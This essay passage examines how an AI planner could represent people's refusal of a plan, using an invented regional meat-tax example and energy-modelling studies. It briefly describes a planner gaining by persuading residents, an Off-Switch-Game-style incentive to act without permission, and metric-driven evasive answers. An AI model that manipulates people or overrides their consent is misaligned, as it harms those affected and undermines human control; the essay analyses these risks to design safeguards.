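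Training AI systems to do well on measures of disempowerment could make them more likely to dodge questions. In the test with 360 prompts, Sharma and colleagues treated a direct answer as disempowering when a user had handed over a value judgement, whereas refusing to answer or turning the question back to the user's own values could count as acceptable. That is sensible if someone asks whether her husband is a bad person. But a resident who asks whether eating less processed meat would lower her risk of cancer is asking about evidence, so asking what matters most to her wouldn't answer the question.

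OpenAI's early default against changing anyone's mind had a similar weakness, because accurate information often changes people's minds. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* instead emphasises intellectual freedom, meaning people should be able to explore and debate ideas without arbitrary restrictions.

John Stuart Mill's example of a man about to cross a damaged bridge suggests a reasonable order of priorities. Someone who sees the danger should warn him, and may hold him back if there is no way to make him understand. If he knows about the damage and still wants to cross, the decision is his. The warning should be as clear as possible because he needs it to decide.

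### A command, a recommendation and a conditional

The same finding can be worded with more or less respect for the reader's right to decide. One example is the finding that, in Humpenöder and colleagues' two pathways to about 1.5°C, the greenhouse gas price in 2050 is $719 a tonne with current diet trends and $412 with the EAT-Lancet diet.

| Wording | What it assumes beyond the model |
|---|---|
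| "Move every region to the EAT-Lancet diet by 2050." | Somebody has the right to decide what the world eats, and readers have no choice to make. |
| "We recommend moving every region to the EAT-Lancet diet by 2050, because it lowers the greenhouse gas price." | Readers care more about a lower price than about the food they would give up. |
| "If you want to limit warming to about 1.5°C at $412 a tonne in 2050 instead of $719, a worldwide move to the EAT-Lancet diet would do it." | Some policy could bring the diet about. Readers choose the goal. |

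The model can't support the command because both pathways reach the same peak temperature, so it can't show that someone who would rather keep the meat and pay the higher price is mistaken. The recommendation may be good advice, but it includes a judgement about how much the lost meat matters, and the model assigns no value to that loss. The recommendation would also be paternalistic under Quong's definition if the advisers had made it because they thought people couldn't be trusted to look after their own health.

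A commenter on the LessWrong post *On OpenAI's Model Spec* argues that AI systems should separate facts from values and prefer the form "if X is what you value then do Y". The commenter adds that there may be an exception for values that everyone shares. This seems right, since a warning to avoid an unsafe bridge doesn't need to include "if you don't want to fall into the river".

Conditional recommendations can still steer people, because somebody chooses which goal goes after the "if". "If you care about your grandchildren, eat less meat" tells people what to do and implies that anyone who refuses doesn't care about their grandchildren. A planner could reduce this problem by also giving a conditional for people who want something else: "If you want to keep eating as you do now, you can still limit warming to about 1.5°C in this model, but with a greenhouse gas price of $719 a tonne in 2050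 and more carbon removal."

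## How should a planner encode missing consent?

A planner has to represent in its calculation that people have refused a plan before it can word a recommendation well. It can do this in at least five ways, which can lead to different recommendations from the same facts.

In an invented example, plan A would halve a region's meat consumption and scores 100. In a consultation, 70% of residents refused it. The planner still gives A a 0.3 chance of being adopted next year, because a vote on a specific tax could turn out differently from a consultation about a general aim. If the government pushes A and it fails, the work already done scores only 10. Plan B, which improves feed and manure storage, scores 60, and the people entitled to decide have agreed to it.

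| Encoding | Figure for comparison with B's 60 | What the planner returns |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint | None | B |
| Penalty with a weight of 50 | 65 | A |
| Penalty with a weight of 60 | 58 | B |
| Probability, at a 0.3 chance | 37 | B |
| Probability, at a 0.6 chance | 64 | A |
| Separate record | 100, marked "not agreed" | Both plans and the gap of 40 |
| Conditional plan | 72 | Ask about A, with B in reserve |

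### Deleting the refused plan

The simplest encoding makes agreement a constraint, so the planner deletes A before comparing scores and returns B. No gain in score can then outweigh a refusal, which is how medicine treats consent. A constraint is also easy to check. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) point out in *Position*, a paper on training neural networks, that a system either meets the level a constraint states or does not, so relaxing the constraint is a visible change. If half of residents must approve, A fails with 30% approval, and a government that wanted A would have to lower the threshold openly.

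The drawback is that ministers see only B and its 60 points. They don't learn that A existed or that respecting the refusal gave up 40 points. Residents don't learn this either, so they have no reason to reconsider. The rule also treats a plan with 49% approval the same as one with 5%.

A planner can recover the missing information by solving the problem twice, with and without the constraint. Roithner, Velasco Herrejon and colleagues did this in *Balancing Act* (2025) for onshore wind power in Norway, where local communities, conservation groups and Sámi reindeer herders have opposed wind farms. The researchers calculated the cheapest electricity system for 2030 under different levels of restriction on land use, which protected nature, wildlife, reindeer herding and neighbours by putting land off limits.

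With only technical limits on where turbines can stand, the system costs about €5 billion a year. Most sets of restrictions raise this by either 8% or 17%. The strictest set keeps turbines 50 kilometres from populated areas, which leaves too little land to meet demand. It raises the cost by €399 billion, almost entirely because the model adds about €23,000 for each megawatt-hour of unmet demand.

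Strict nature protection seems to account for the increase from 8% to 17%. If so, extending the ban from the most important herding areas to all land that reindeer use added very little. Calculating the cost of a refusal can therefore help the people refusing, by showing how cheaply a country could respect their wishes.

Roithner and colleagues based the restrictions on policy documents, licence decisions, research and newspaper articles, and suggest that future studies design them with the people concerned. *Engaging young people for a more inclusive national energy transition* (2025) comes closer by using young Norwegians' own choices. Their choices about landscape, technology and regions raised the system's cost by up to about 25%, while their choices about power lines and trade lowered it by 6% to 7%. In the strictest case, the choices about landscape, technology and regions reduced onshore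 wind from about 40% of capacity to nothing. These are still preferences about a national system, and no village had agreed to host a turbine.

### Subtracting points for refusal

A planner can instead keep A and lower its score:

adjusted score = score − w × share of people who refuse.

With a weight w of 50, A scores 100 − 35 = 65 and beats B. With a weight of 60, A scores 100 − 42 = 58 and loses to B. The ranking changes when w is about 57, and that threshold has nothing to do with the residents or their reasons.

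The weight is easier to judge when converted to money. If each point is worth $1 million and the region has a million residents, a weight of 50 means the planner will override a refusal whenever the gain exceeds $50 per person who refuses. Designers may never notice that they have chosen that sum, and few would defend it in public.

Ramirez and colleagues object that a penalty weight has no meaning on its own, because its effect depends on the scale of the other terms in the calculation. Lowering it also relaxes the requirement, which can look like routine tuning. An analyst who changed w from 60 to 50 while adjusting the model would stop 700,000 refusals from affecting the outcome. A new estimate of methane emissions could do the same. If it raised A's score to 110, A would win even with a weight of 60.

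Sometimes no weight gives the result people want. Suppose a compromise, plan C, scores 75, and 35% of residents refuse it. C beats A only if the weight is above 71, and beats B only if it is below 43, so no weight selects C. A constraint that no more than 40% may refuse would select it. Ramirez and colleagues prove that this happens in a simple problem with one variable, and argue that it can also happen when training neural networks. Even where a suitable weight may exist, it can be hard to find. In one of their experiments, a model had to give one answer an average probability of at least 70%. None of the 20 weights they tried brought it close to that level. The nearest one overshot, leaving the model 74% accurate, compared with 84% when they made the 70% minimum a constraint.

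Ramirez and colleagues recommend penalties for soft preferences and for quantities with no clear threshold. Penalties suit many of the small decisions in a plan. If 70% of diners would slightly prefer the lasagne on Tuesday, a canteen can reasonably weigh that against a lower carbon footprint. But a penalty is a bad way to represent a refusal by someone entitled to refuse.

### Multiplying by the chance of success

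Another option is to treat refusal as a risk. A's expected score is then

0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 10 = 37,

and the planner recommends B. A government with a deadline needs this figure, because A's 100 points are of little use if the plan will probably fail. The 0.3 is also less arbitrary than a penalty weight. If a planner makes many such forecasts, anyone can check how often the plans went through.

This creates a problem when the planner can influence the chance it is estimating. Each percentage point it adds raises A's expected score by 0.9 points. If it can raise the chance to 0.6, A's expected score reaches 64 and exceeds B's. A planner that writes the leaflets, answers residents' questions or suggests a date for the vote therefore gains by persuading people, and AI systems are already more persuasive than expert debaters. The planner gains just as much from methods that change nobody's mind,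 such as attaching the meat tax to a popular budget.

An expected score rewards a planner only for convincing people. Meinard and Tsoukiàs wanted to avoid this danger, so they required an adviser to search for counterarguments as well.

A sensible rule would fix the chance of consent at its value before the planner communicates with anyone, then give the planner credit for increases that come from changing the plan but not from presenting the same plan more persuasively. If the planner changes A so that canteen food improves before the tax begins, and more residents then support it, the increase should count. The two kinds of increase will sometimes be hard to tell apart, for instance when the planner adds a small rebate mainly so that the government can advertise it.

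### Reporting the score and the refusal separately

Constraints, penalties and probabilities all combine the score with the refusal before anyone sees the result. A separate record keeps the two apart. It lists A with a score of 100, marked "not agreed", along with who refused, and B with a score of 60, marked "agreed". The score gap is the difference in score between the best plan and the best plan that people have agreed to, here 40 points.

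The score gap measures the loss from a refusal only by the planner's own objective. If that objective is avoided emissions, the 40 points include no deduction for the meals residents would give up.

The gap also depends on what else the planner may change. In the regional case, the government had already protected the cement works. Suppose the best available scores are these:

| | Cement works protected | Cement works open to change |
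|---|---|---|
| No cut in meat | 60 | 85 |
| Meat cut by half | 100 | 105 |

The residents' refusal leads to a loss of 40 points if the cement works stays protected, but only 20 if it doesn't. Reporting only the 40-point loss would attribute all of it to the residents, when it results partly from the government's promise to the cement industry. The Norwegian study found a similar effect. Allowing new power lines lowered the system's cost by up to 30% in most scenarios, and greatly reduced the extra cost of the strictest limits on wind farms.

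The 85-point plan isn't agreed either, because nobody has asked the people who work at the cement works. Until they agree, the score gap remains 40.

Both scores must also come from the same model with the same assumptions, so the difference between the UK government's cost estimate and its climate adviser's is not a score gap.

### Searching between the best plan and the agreed one

A gap of 40 points may only mean that the planner has not looked for anything between A and B. Energy modellers have a method for this, called modelling to generate alternatives. Lombardi, van Greevenbroek and colleagues (2025), in *Near-optimal energy planning strategies with modeling to generate alternatives*, describe how it works:

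1. Find the cheapest plan.
2. Decide how much extra cost would be acceptable, such as 2%.
3. Make that limit a constraint, so that every plan within it counts as good enough.
4. Search the remaining plans for ones that differ as much as possible from the cheapest.

In the oldest version of step 4, the model repeatedly penalises whatever its earlier plans relied on. If the first plan builds mostly wind farms, the next search avoids wind farms.

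The alternatives can differ greatly from the cheapest plan. Lombardi and colleagues compared six studies of electricity and energy systems in Europe and the western United States. With 2% extra cost allowed, wind capacity could change by up to 47%, and solar by up to 68%, of the total renewable capacity in the cheapest plan. These are the largest changes, so a typical alternative differs less. Still, if a village opposes a wind farm, the country might be able to avoid building it at very little extra cost.

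For the regional plan, the planner could require a score of at least 90 and then look for the plan that cuts meat the least. Suppose it finds one that scores 92, cuts meat by 30% and leaves hospital menus alone. If residents agreed to this plan, the score gap would fall from 40 to 8.

The method is most useful when nobody can write the objection down as a formula. Lombardi and colleagues note that a cost-minimising model can include public opposition only as a strict constraint, although the real limits of opposition are blurred. Residents may not know exactly what they dislike about A until they see a version without that feature.

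A model can produce far more alternatives than anyone could read, so someone has to choose which ones to look for. *Human-in-the-loop MGA to generate energy system design options matching stakeholder needs* (Lombardi and Pfenninger, 2024) feeds people's preferences back into the search, so that later plans resemble the ones they liked. Its test on Portugal's energy system used artificial preferences, so we don't yet know whether real people would answer as consistently. A plan that resembles ones people liked also still needs their agreement.

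### Answering "why not A?"

People reading the record will want to know why the planner prefers one plan to another. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) reports a study in which 15 people were shown computer-generated plans and asked 168 questions about them. About 90% were contrastive questions, about why the plan did one thing rather than another.

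The researchers answer such a question by turning it into a constraint. If a resident asks why the planner recommends B rather than a plan that leaves farms alone, the planner adds the requirement "leave farms alone", solves the problem again and shows the two plans side by side. The resident can then add another requirement and repeat the process. A planner that reports both A and B has already made this comparison for the question "why not A?", and can answer that A scores 40 points more but 70% of residents refused it.

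In a second experiment with 20 people, half saw the differences between the plans highlighted along with their costs, and the others saw only the two plans. The first group typically answered "somewhat agree" to statements that the explanations were satisfying, while the second group was typically neutral. The study was small and measured satisfaction rather than understanding, but it suggests that a record should point out what differs between A and B. Some participants still wanted to know the reason for each choice, which a comparison alone doesn't give.

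Asking can also expose a mistake. When Krarup and colleagues added randomly generated requirements to hard problems, the planner often found a better plan than its original one. A resident's "why not?" might therefore reveal that A was never optimal.

*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) explains a plan by finding which goals conflict. A minimal conflict is a set of goals that no plan can achieve together, although dropping any one makes the rest achievable. In the paper's example, a parent wants to shop, cook dinner and take the children to a match. Dinner and the match are both in the evening, so the answer to "How can I find time to cook?" is to give up the match.

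The region has a similar conflict if the government wants at least 80 points. It can't reach 80, leave diets alone and protect the cement works all at once, but it can do any two. If residents ask why they can't keep their current diets, the planner can reply that they can, provided the government accepts a lower target or lets the cement works change. This answer is better than "A is optimal" because it shows that the conflict involves other people's demands as well as the residents'.

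Fouilhé and colleagues gave 131 people 15 minutes to plan a family's afternoon with 19 goals and 224 minimal conflicts. One group chose questions from a fixed list, and the other could ask a language model questions in ordinary words. People rated the language model as more helpful, but the plans made with it were hardly better, averaging 20.8 out of 27 points compared with 20.5. Feeling well informed is therefore weak evidence of a better decision. The researchers also told participants what each goal was worth, whereas residents would have to work out for themselves how much meat matters compared with emissions.

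### What a consent record needs to contain

The words "agreed" and "not agreed" are too short to be reliable. A record of consent should contain enough detail for a stranger to judge whether it covers the plan under discussion. For the two plans it might look like this:

| Field | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the government asked | 2,000 residents chosen by lot | All 900 livestock farms and the regional council |
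| What it told them | The size of the cut and the emissions saved, but no tax rate | The cost, the grants and the alternatives |
| Answer | 70% refused | Every farm signed, and the council voted in favour |
| Date | March 2026 | May 2026 |
| Scope | Halving meat consumption in general | New feed and storage on these farms for ten years |
| Right to withdraw | Not applicable | Any farm may leave with a year's notice |

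The table shows that residents rejected A as a general aim, without knowing the tax rate. Their refusal was therefore less specific than it looks from the number, and nobody knows what they think of a particular tax. This gap would have been more serious if they had said yes, because a government could have claimed their agreement for a tax of any size.

The date matters because people agree under particular circumstances. If the cost of manure storage doubled, the signatures from May would no longer show that the farms accepted the plan. The record could list in advance the changes that require the government to ask again.

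A right to withdraw consent is useful only while something can still be undone. European data protection law requires organisations that rely on consent to be able to prove it, and to make withdrawing as easy as agreeing. A farm can leave a feed programme almost as easily as it joined, but it can't return a storage tank that is already in the ground. The consent record should therefore include the step after which withdrawal would be too late.

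The record also needs separate entries for "refused", "forecast" and "not asked". The students in the Bristol dining hall belong under "not asked", and a simulated poll belongs under "forecast" however accurate it is.

For a group decision, the record should name the people whose consent is missing. Dong and colleagues require their voting rules to be able to identify a group responsible for each option's exclusion. Ministers would then know whether to talk to cattle farmers or to parents of schoolchildren.

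### Asking first and keeping B in reserve

A record describes the situation but doesn't tell the government what to do next. A conditional plan does: ask residents about a specific version of A, carry it out if they agree, and otherwise carry out B. If the chance of agreement is 0.3, this plan is worth

0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 60 = 72.

That is 12 points more than choosing B immediately, so asking is worth up to 12 points. The 12 is the 40-point gap in score multiplied by the 0.3 chance that residents will say yes.

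Keeping B available also makes the residents' answer more meaningful, because it gives them a reasonable alternative to A. If a government says "accept the meat tax or we will do nothing about emissions", some residents may vote yes only because they fear inaction. If B is available, they can refuse A without giving up on cutting emissions.

The advantage disappears if asking costs too much, takes too long or damages B:

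| Situation | Value of asking first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Asking is free and harmless | 72 | Ask |
| Asking costs 15 points | 57 | B now |
| Asking takes two years, and both plans lose 10% of their value each year | 58 | B now |
| A refusal ruins B, leaving only 10 points | 37 | B now |

A refusal could ruin B if the farmers' agreement expired during the campaign, or if a bitter argument about meat made them distrust the whole programme. Asking is worthwhile as long as a refusal would take less than about 17 of B's 60 points. Going ahead without asking may be even more dangerous. Norway's onshore wind capacity grew from 0.86 gigawatts in 2014 to 5 in 2021, and that year its supreme court ruled that two wind farms already built at Fosen violated the human rights of Sámi herders. According to Roithner and colleagues, strong opposition then stopped almost all new wind farm construction,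 presumably including some projects that neighbours would have accepted.

The government can protect B by choosing early steps that suit both plans. *Exploring Low-Regret Energy System Transition Pathways with Modeling to Generate Alternatives* (Schricker, Schmitt et al., 2026) studies this kind of choice for an industrial energy system in Germany that faces uncertain prices. It measures regret, which is how much more a plan costs than the best plan for the prices that actually occur. A plan designed for one set of prices could have a regret of up to 30.9% under another, while the plan with the smallest worst-case regret had at most 2.2%.

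They also measured how much each investment narrowed the company's remaining choices. Buying surplus equipment that the company would hardly use narrowed them more than buying equipment it would run. Similarly, a government that tries to keep both plans open by paying for half of each could have too little money left to complete either.

Judging by regret can change the decision about asking. Suppose asking lowers the result by 15 points, which makes it slightly worse on average than choosing B. But choosing B could miss out on 40 points if residents would have accepted A, and pushing A could lose 50. Asking never loses more than 15, so a cautious government would ask. However, this rule ignores how likely each answer is, so a government following it would ask even if residents were almost certain to refuse.

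A deeper problem with the conditional plan is that it values asking only as a source of information. Suppose the planner were 95% sure that residents would agree. Pushing A without asking would be worth 95.5, and asking first would be worth 98. If asking subtracted 3 points, the planner would recommend going ahead without permission. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a similar pattern in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), in which a robot's incentive to let a person switch it off disappears once it is certain what the person wants. A planner therefore needs a separate rule that A can't go ahead until residents actually say yes, however likely they are to agree.

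### Three objections

Publishing A's score may put pressure on the people who refused it. After a headline like "Residents' refusal lowers region's score by 40 points", everyone else may blame them, and the pressure is worse when the record names a small group, such as the owners of 20 cattle farms. The record could describe such a group by its interest and leave out its members' names. It should also show how much other people's demands lower the score, such as the promise to the cement works, so that one group's refusal doesn't look like the only obstacle.

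Asking repeatedly creates pressure too. If each vote on A independently had a 30% chance of passing, A would have a 66% chance of passing at least once in three votes, even if nobody had become more favourable to it. Real votes are not independent, but a government that can keep asking and needs to win only once still has an advantage. The record should therefore list earlier refusals, and the government should ask again only if the plan or the circumstances have changed substantially.

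A planner should delete any plan that no government could properly propose. If the highest-scoring plan forcibly removed a village from its land, listing it with a score of 100 and the label "not agreed" would treat eviction as a normal option awaiting approval. The meat tax can stay in the list because a government may put it to a vote.

A label is also easy to ignore. If the list is sorted by score, A comes first, and a busy minister may remember the 100 and forget the refusal. Meinard and Tsoukiàs point out that advisers routinely rely on reports, databases and software from earlier advice. An adviser could easily copy A's score into another model without the words "not agreed".

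Storing the score and the consent record together would help, but the safest remedy depends on what the planner can do. A planner that only writes reports can show A, because people still have to act on it. A system that can itself place orders for canteens or pay farmers can also show A, but it should treat consent as a constraint when it acts and be unable to carry out any step of A without a valid record of agreement.

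The last objection is that harm to others may be too urgent to wait for agreement. If a river is about to flood a town and the only way to save the town is to open a gate onto one farmer's empty field, the authorities should open the gate and compensate her afterwards. A planner that deletes this option because she hasn't answered the phone is following a bad rule.

The flood provides two reasons for acting without agreement, but other cases may provide only one. Urgency is a reason not to ask, but only if the harm would happen before people could answer. Severe harm to others may be a reason to go ahead even after people have refused. A regional vote on meat takes months and the emissions build up over decades, so urgency does not excuse the government from asking. It could still argue that the harm to people abroad is serious enough to override a refusal, but it would have to explain why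 B, or a change to the cement works, would not prevent enough of that harm.

If a government overrides a refusal, the planner should still encode the refusal as "not agreed". It should also record who made the decision, what harm they meant to prevent, and when the measure ends unless someone renews it.
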